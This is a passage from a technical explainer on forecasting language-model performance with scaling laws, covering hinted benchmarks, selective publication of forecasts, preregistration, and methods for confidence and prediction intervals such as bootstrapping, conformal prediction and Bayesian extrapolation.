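One response is to forecast a quantity that changes more smoothly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval also used the logarithm of the success rate. In the ten-step example, taking the logarithm turns the product of ten probabilities into a sum, so the curve is much less abrupt.

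Another option is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this for models spanning about five orders of magnitude in training compute. With one attempt, the fitted exponent was 0.120 and the curve had a clear floor. With 100 attempts, the exponent was 0.325 and the floor almost vanished, leaving a nearly pure power law. But sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may still be useless to someone who needs the first answer to be right.

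A two-stage forecast handles the smooth change in loss separately from the more abrupt change in accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first use model size and training tokens to predict a task-specific loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. They then use a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Using a series of small models that took about 1% of the target models' compute to train, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points.

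The second stage of a two-stage forecast can magnify a small error in the first, especially where accuracy is improving fastest. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and rises from 10% to 90% as the task loss falls by 0.5 nats. An error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss then shifts the accuracy forecast by more than 4 points near 50% accuracy, but by less than 1 point near 5%.

Fitting the second curve also requires some models that score above chance, and a small ladder may have none. In Marin's Delphi ladder, accuracy on hard benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, so the team fitted the second curve to models from other developers. This assumes that a given probability on the correct answer corresponds to the same accuracy in every model family, and Marin could not test that assumption with the Delphi ladder.

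### Hinted benchmarks

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier until even small models can score. In one method, truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, masking, it sees the solution with some of the words hidden. A third, logit mixing, lets a stronger "teacher" model influence the choice of each token. The hint level H measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

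They fit a single law to the scores at every hint level:

accuracy = max( F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃) )

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and L are the forecast curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a minimum that keeps the forecast flat for very weak models. Inside the brackets, raising the hint size H by one unit has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. Small models with hints can therefore trace the part of the curve that large models will follow without hints. To forecast a large model's score, one enters its C and sets H to zero.

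The team tested logit mixing on Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the problems. A logit-mixing law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of that model's compute, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOPs.

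They also used truncation and masking on four families of released models, with problems from the AIME mathematics competition and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across all the families and benchmarks in the main comparison, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

The ordinary curve was a weak baseline in many of these cases. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. Few developers would trust a curve fitted to two scores near zero. The main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scores above zero on the original benchmark, where an ordinary fit would have more usable data. The 21 points therefore come from hard cases, for which the alternative might be no forecast at all.

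Repeated runs greatly reduced the forecast error of logit mixing. Most of the original Delphi budgets had one random seed, and van Adrichem and colleagues trained more models so that every budget below 10²³ FLOPs had three. Averaged over nine choices of fitted models, the error was 10.2 points with only the original seeds and 3.3 points with all of them.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the type of hint. On Delphi, masking and truncation each had large errors in long extrapolations, but in opposite directions, so their average did well. These errors may not cancel elsewhere. Weak models also make poor use of written hints. No Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs scored more than 12% under truncation, even when shown the whole solution. Logit mixing avoids this problem, but it needs a good teacher that uses the same tokenizer. Forecasts were poor when the teacher was the largest fitted model in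 each released family. Truncation and masking require a worked solution to every problem.

### Which forecasts get published

Successful forecasts are more likely to be published than failed ones, because a company may announce a good forecast alongside a new model but has little reason to publish a bad one. This selection can make forecasts look much more accurate than they are. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, and developers publish only the forecasts that are within 1%. They would publish 38% of their forecasts, with an average absolute error of 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for all forecasts.

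Selection also happens during training. Developers use scaling laws to spot faults, so they may stop or repair a run whose loss drifts above the predicted curve. The runs that finish will then tend to agree with the forecast, partly because developers used it to decide which runs to stop or repair.

Retrospective tests also leave a researcher free to report whichever formula, set of small runs or validation text best predicted the large model.

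Registering the forecast before the run removes most of this freedom, but few teams do it. Several of the clearest examples come from Marin. Besides Delphi, it registered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters and a budget of 10²³ FLOPs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model reached a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better for the model, it is a forecasting error just as a higher one would be. If every better result counts as a success, a team can succeed simply by forecasting a higher loss than it expects.

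Registration can also be incomplete. Li and Liu recorded a timestamped forecast for their Hero Run a few hours before the next evaluation, but in their own version-controlled files instead of an independent registry. They settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived. They also forecast a final loss of 2.031, but on 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed about 15% of the way through, so there was no final loss to compare with the forecast.

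Choshen's team avoided selective reporting of forecasts by scoring scaling laws across a large collection of models. But this cannot correct for bias in which models are available, because developers seldom release the ones that went wrong.

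## Confidence and prediction intervals in practice

Comparing a forecast with a finished model shows how large the error was. To judge whether the error was surprising, a reader also needs the range that the forecasters expected, and published ranges allow for very different things. A forecast from a scaling law can go wrong for at least five reasons:

- Seed noise changes the loss of every fitted run, and of the new run as well.
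- A different sample of runs, with other model sizes or amounts of data, would have given a different fit.
- The optimizer that fits the law may stop early or settle in a poor local minimum.
- The formula may have the wrong shape.
- Conditions may change beyond the data, for example because the curve has a break there or the developer changes the recipe.

Most published intervals deal with the first two at best.

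### Resampling whole runs

When researchers resample whole runs with replacement and refit the scaling law each time, the spread of the refits reflects both the seed noise in the fitted runs and the choice of runs. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, the curvature coefficient was nearly uncorrelated with the other parameters across the refits, because no other term can produce the bend.

Bootstrapping over runs suits large collections of runs better than short ladders. A resample of n runs leaves out any given run with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 33% for five runs and approaches 37% as n grows. If a ladder has only one run at its largest size, about a third of the refits therefore omit that size and fit a shorter ladder.

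In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) start every refit from scratch, so the spread of the estimates also shows whether the optimizer sometimes gets stuck. The spread cannot reveal a fault that affects every refit, such as the early stopping that caused the narrow Chinchilla intervals.

Resampling does not test the formula being fitted. *Machine Learning for Electron-Scale Turbulence Modeling in W7-X* (2025), which fits a scaling law to simulations of a fusion device, notes that its intervals, even with 10,000 resamples, measure only how much the coefficients depend on the training points. They do not show that the formula is right or that it holds outside the region explored.

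Resampling can also create false precision if researchers treat the resamples as new experiments. Bryant and Liu compare their formula with five older ones by refitting all six to the same 200 resamples. On runs from Porian and colleagues, their formula predicted the highest-compute runs better than its closest rival in 62% of the resamples. They test such shares against a coin toss, which gives a p-value below 0.001 here. With the same data and the same share, 50 resamples would give a p-value of 0.12, and 2,000 would give one close to zero. The 62% is more informative, because it means redrawing the runs changes the winner more than a third of the time.

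### Resampling the residuals

A residual bootstrap keeps every model size and amount of data in place and redraws the errors instead. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, used one for a model that generates sequences of stock-market orders. They trained five model sizes, from 10 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on four amounts of data, from 1 to 31.9 billion tokens, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the 20 losses. In each of 2,000 repetitions, they drew 20 residuals ε* with replacement, created artificial losses

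L* = L_fitted · e^(ε*)

and refitted the law.

| Parameter | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.379 | 0.259 to 0.510 |
| β | 0.312 | 0.193 to 0.456 |
| E | 5.370 | 4.972 to 5.562 |

Zhang and colleagues say these intervals assume the formula is right and apply only to their grid of sizes and data. They add that the intervals leave out variation between repeated runs because they trained only one model at each setting. The residuals do contain some seed noise, but without repeats nobody can separate it from misfit. The intervals are also slightly too narrow because a formula with five free parameters fits some of the noise in 20 runs, which makes the residuals about 13% smaller than the true errors.

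The parameters are very uncertain, yet the formula predicted well within the grid. When Zhang and colleagues left out each model size in turn and refitted, the average prediction error was 0.66%, and 0.53% for the largest size. Errors in the parameters largely cancel inside the range of the data, but they may not far beyond it. The formula gives a loss of about 5.82 for the largest run. The floor could be anywhere from 4.97 to 5.56, so the loss that further scaling could remove is between 0.26 and 0.85.

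Resampling residuals at random assumes that errors are equally large at every scale, since a large residual from a tiny model can be assigned to the largest one. The wild bootstrap avoids this by keeping each residual at its own data point and randomly flipping only its sign. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses 4,000 such refits for many of its curves, then adjusts the percentiles with the BCa method, which corrects for bias and for a standard error that changes with the parameter's value.

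Neither version corrects for a wrong formula. If the true curve bends, the residuals form an arc, which both versions treat as noise. The interval widens somewhat but stays centred on the wrong curve.

### Refitting to 90% of the data

Some researchers refit the law to random subsets instead. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times and use only some of their parameters, called experts, on each pass. They refitted the law 100 times, each time to a random 90% of their more than 1,000 loss measurements, drawn without replacement. They reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting estimates as 90% confidence intervals, and took the narrow intervals as evidence that the estimates were stable.

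The intervals would be narrow in any case, because any two of the subsets share at least eight-ninths of their data. The average of n measurements with standard deviation s shows how much this matters. Its true variance is

s²/n

Across subsets of m measurements drawn without replacement, the variance of the average is

(s²/m)·(1 − m/n) = s²·(n − m)/(n·m)

The factor 1 − m/n is there because a subset that contains nearly everything can hardly differ from the whole. Dividing the second variance by the first and taking the square root gives

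spread of the refits / true standard error = √((n − m)/m)

For 90% subsets this ratio is √(0.1/0.9), or one third, so the interval should be three times as wide. For 80% subsets the ratio is one half, and for 50% subsets it is 1, so half-samples need no correction. In large samples, the same ratio holds approximately for fitted parameters, because each measurement shifts them slightly, much as it shifts an average.

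Chen and colleagues report an interval of 0.318 to 0.335 for the exponent that describes how much additional experts increase the benefit of looping. Rescaling would widen the interval from 0.017 to 0.05. The exponent would still be clearly above zero, so the conclusion that additional experts increase the benefit would not change.

The interval may still be too narrow. The settings listed for the sweep make only 450 combinations, so many of the 1,000 measurements probably come from different points in the same runs. A method that treats those measurements as independent would again understate the uncertainty.

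For the best design at a given compute and memory budget, all 100 refits gave the same model, so the reported intervals have zero width, and tripling them changes nothing. The candidates were 300 widely spaced designs, so the fitted parameters can shift without changing which design comes out best. One of the selected designs also uses 1.6 billion parameters per token, more than any model in the fit.

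Chen and colleagues cite the Chinchilla study as a precedent for their method. In the caption describing that study's 80% samples, Hoffmann and colleagues do not specify whether they replaced each run after drawing it. Their intervals would be half as wide as they should be if they did not, and about 12% too wide if they did. Either way, the effect is far too small to explain an interval for Approach 3 that was about 46 times too narrow. It could matter for Approach 2, where doubling the width of the interval for a would change it from 0.46–0.53 to about 0.43–0.58, which still excludes Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 0.73.

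### Resampling only the test runs

An interval can also describe a forecast's error rather than the forecast itself. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) fitted four laws to the accuracy of image models that had processed up to 50 million images, counting repeats, and tested the laws on models that had processed up to 400 million. It then kept the fitted laws fixed, resampled the test results 10,000 times and recalculated the average error each time.

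For models trained on one collection of satellite images, the new law had an average error of 0.93 percentage points (95% interval 0.56 to 1.37). A simpler law based only on the total number of images processed had an average error of 1.16 points (0.92 to 1.42). For models trained on ImageNet, the new law did worse, with an average error of 9.5 points (6.2 to 12.9) compared with 5.1 (3.8 to 6.3) for the simpler law.

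These intervals show how much the average depends on which 23 or 24 test results it includes. Barseghyan and colleagues note that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from random seeds and from fitting the laws. They trained each model with one seed, and runs with different budgets shared the early part of their training, so the test results are not independent. Since every law was evaluated on the same resampled tests, an interval for the difference between two laws would compare them better than two separate intervals.

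### From the curve to a single run

A shortcut called the delta method needs no resampling. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses it for forecasts of task performance. One first works out how much the forecast changes when each parameter changes slightly, and writes these slopes as a list, J. The fit also gives a table, Cov, of how uncertain the parameters are and how they vary together. The variance of the forecast is then approximately

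σ² = Jᵀ·Cov·J

For a straight line, this reduces to the forecast-variance formula given earlier. The interval extends t·σ on either side of the forecast, where t comes from Student's t-distribution to account for the small number of runs. With ten runs and four parameters, t is 2.45 for a 95% interval, compared with 1.96 for many runs.

A confidence interval for the fitted curve covers only uncertainty in the curve, so a prediction interval for a new run must also include the variance of that run's own noise. This noise can add more to the interval's width than uncertainty in the curve does. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and finds that their width comes mainly from the scatter of individual scores rather than from uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Adding more models to the fit would therefore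 narrow these intervals only slightly.

One can also train a network to predict the range directly, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does with quantile regression. For the 90th percentile, for example, the training loss is nine times as large when the result is above the network's output as when it is the same distance below. The learned ranges apply to new models only if those models behave like the ones in the training data.

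### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from the errors that a method has actually made. The basic version works as follows:

1. Fit the scaling law to some of the runs.
2. Predict the losses of n other runs, called the calibration runs.
3. Record the size of each error, on a logarithmic scale, and sort the errors.
4. For a 90% interval, take the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9·(n + 1) rounded up.
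5. Extend the new forecast by that amount in both directions.

If the new run's error comes from the same source as the calibration errors, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 19 calibration runs there are 20 possible ranks, so the chance that the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error is 18/20, or 90%. This does not require normal errors or a correct formula, because a bad formula makes larger calibration errors and so gets a wider interval. But a 90% interval requires at least nine calibration runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

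The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the errors would be just as probable in any other order. This assumption is less plausible for extrapolation, because the new run is larger than all the others and forecast errors usually grow with distance from the data. In the earlier example with five runs and a target at 316 times the largest budget, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2.47σ, where σ is the noise of one run. Within the range of the data, the standard deviation averages about 1.15σ. A 90% interval calibrated on extra runs from inside that range would contain the result at the target only about 55% of the time.

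Bryant and Liu try to reduce this problem by calibrating on errors that come from extrapolation. They sort the runs by compute, or by whichever quantity they want to extrapolate, and fit the law to the lowest 40%. They predict all the remaining runs and record the errors. Then they raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points and repeat until it passes 85%. The middle 90% of the pooled errors gives the interval. They treat overestimates and underestimates separately, so if the law usually predicts too low a loss, the interval extends further upwards.

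A bootstrap interval for the curve shrinks as runs accumulate, even if the formula is consistently off. This method is meant to capture such errors, but it measures them only over the extrapolation distances available in the data. If the runs cover three orders of magnitude evenly, the longest test extrapolates 63-fold, and fewer than a quarter of the errors come from extrapolating more than tenfold. The same run also appears in the pool several times, so the exact 90% guarantee no longer applies.

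Bryant and Liu show these intervals for seven large runs from the Farseer project, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times the largest compute in the fit. Their own formula and Farseer's had narrow intervals and forecasts close to the measured losses, while the Chinchilla formula had a wider interval and predicted too high a loss. Seven runs are too few to measure coverage. Even if all seven results fell inside a 90% interval, the true coverage could be as low as 65%, since intervals with 65% coverage would contain all seven results about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

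A simulation can measure coverage more precisely. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated data resembling the results of Pythia, a series of open language models, and tested intervals at scales beyond the calibration range. Nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares had 61.3% coverage. Conformal intervals with a 90% target were wider and had 89.7% coverage.

The comparison may exaggerate the failure of least squares. If the least-squares intervals are for the curve, they need not contain 95% of individual results. In the five-run example, a 95% confidence interval for the middle of the line would contain a new run there only 58% of the time, even with the right formula. The figures are also for joint coverage. If this means that the intervals at every tested scale must contain their results at once, valid 95% intervals at ten independent scales would all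 do so 60% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that their intervals reach the stated coverage for any fitted law, whatever the distribution of the errors. Proofs of this kind still assume exchangeability, however. The good simulation result therefore does not guarantee 90% coverage for a real model at 100 times the calibrated scale, where the formula may fail in a way that no smaller run would show.

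### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecast begins with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible curve before seeing the data. Curves that fit the observed runs well then become more probable, and the others less. Averaging the predictions of all the curves, weighted by their new probabilities, gives the posterior predictive distribution for the next result. The forecast can include curves of many different shapes, unlike a bootstrap of a single formula.

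*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer trained on artificial scaling curves. The network learns to predict the distribution of later points on each curve from the earlier ones. Given a real set of runs, it produces a forecast in one step, without fitting a formula. TabPFN, which improved the Delphi forecasts, works on the same principle.

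The artificial curves are the prior, and they come in three kinds. Some fall without a break. Some fall throughout but have one to three breaks, at random places. The rest fall, rise and fall again, to imitate double descent. Lee and colleagues also restrict where the observed part of a curve can end:

- If a curve falls without a break, the observed part can end anywhere.
- If a falling curve has breaks, the observed part must extend past the last one.
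- If a curve rises in the middle, the observed part must end during the rise or the final fall.

Together these rules determine which breaks the network predicts. Every training example with rising observed losses later turned downwards, so when losses are rising the network predicts a turn and estimates where it will come. If the losses are falling, it predicts no further break, because no such training example had one.

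Lee and colleagues deliberately leave out future breaks when the curve is falling. They argue that after a fall "almost anything could happen", and that allowing for unexpected breaks would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. They report better results than both single-formula fits and other Bayesian methods, especially with few observations. But language-model losses normally fall as models grow, so the intervals leave out future breaks in the case that matters most to developers. If a break occurred before the target in 10% of forecasts and always put the result outside the interval, a 95% interval that assumes no break would contain the result only 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%, of the time.

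### A narrow exponent and a wide forecast

Even a correct interval can mislead a reader who looks only at the parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues' 95% interval for a, the exponent for the best model size, runs from 0.478 to 0.548, about 7% on either side of the estimate.

Suppose that the best ratio at 10²¹ FLOPs is known to be exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer wants the ratio at 10²⁶. Because N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), the ratio grows as

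D/N ∝ C^(1−2a)

Over five orders of magnitude, the ratio changes by a factor of 10^(5·(1−2a)).

| Exponent a | Tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOPs | Best model size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.478 | 33 | 0.7 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 0.513 | 15 | 1.1 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 0.548 | 6.6 | 1.6 trillion | 10 trillion |

An interval of ±7% around the exponent becomes a fivefold range for the ratio. An error in the exponent affects the ratio twice, because a larger model also leaves less compute for data, and the effect grows with the distance of the extrapolation. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the ratio at 10²¹ FLOPs is not known exactly.

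How much this matters depends on the decision. If the middle row is right, training the model in either of the other rows wastes only about 6% of the compute, because loss changes little near the optimum. But a developer who has to collect the training text in advance needs to know whether to gather 10 trillion or 23 trillion tokens.

### What a reader needs to know

The type of interval determines which errors it can include. The table assumes that researchers apply each method correctly and rescale the subsets. The table also includes the certified envelopes of Mlodozeniec and Frei, which bound the forecasts of all near-best fits of one formula.

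| Type of interval | Seed noise | Sample of runs | Optimizer | Formula | Change beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Fitted runs only | No | No | No | No |
| Bootstrap over runs | Fitted runs only | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Residual or wild bootstrap | Fitted runs only | No | Partly | No | No |
| Subsets without replacement | Fitted runs only | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Resampled test runs | No | Test runs only | No | No | No |
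| Certified envelope | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Conformal | Yes | Partly | Partly | Over tested distances | No |
| Bayesian predictive | Yes | Yes | No search needed | Curves in the prior | Breaks in the prior |

Readers also need the details of the experiment, and *Predict before you train* (2026), on models for particle physics, provides most of them. The team fitted its law to 136 combinations of model size and compute at ten budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. It then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute, and the forecasts were within 1% of the measured losses. However, for each combination in the fit, the team kept only the best run from a search over learning rates and seeds, so the fitted points do not show how much repeated runs vary.

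A full report of a forecast should include:

- the number of runs, the number of seeds at each setting, and the scatter between seeds
- the range of model sizes, amounts of data and compute in the fit
- the extrapolation factor
- the forecasts of rival formulas fitted to the same runs
- the error on held-out larger runs, and how far beyond the fit they were
- the type of interval and its stated coverage, with the number of refits and how each one started

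Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) name two budgets in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, which makes the extrapolation factor easy to see. The sweep budget is the most compute used by any fitted run, and the production budget is the compute used by the final run. They test their recommendations at up to 12 times the sweep budget.

Rival formulas also belong in the report because their ranking can change with the data, and an interval from one formula doesn't reflect this. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted best in 16 of 18 tests in their own paper, but Baron and colleagues generally found that another team's formula fitted their runs better.

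Suppose a team fits 48 runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with three seeds at each of 16 settings, and forecasts a loss of 2.10 at 10²³ FLOPs. A bootstrap over runs, with seed noise added, gives a 90% prediction interval of 2.07 to 2.13. A second formula that did equally well on the held-out runs forecasts 2.04. If the team leaves out this second forecast, readers won't see that the choice of formula matters more than the noise, and they will think the forecast is more certain than it is.
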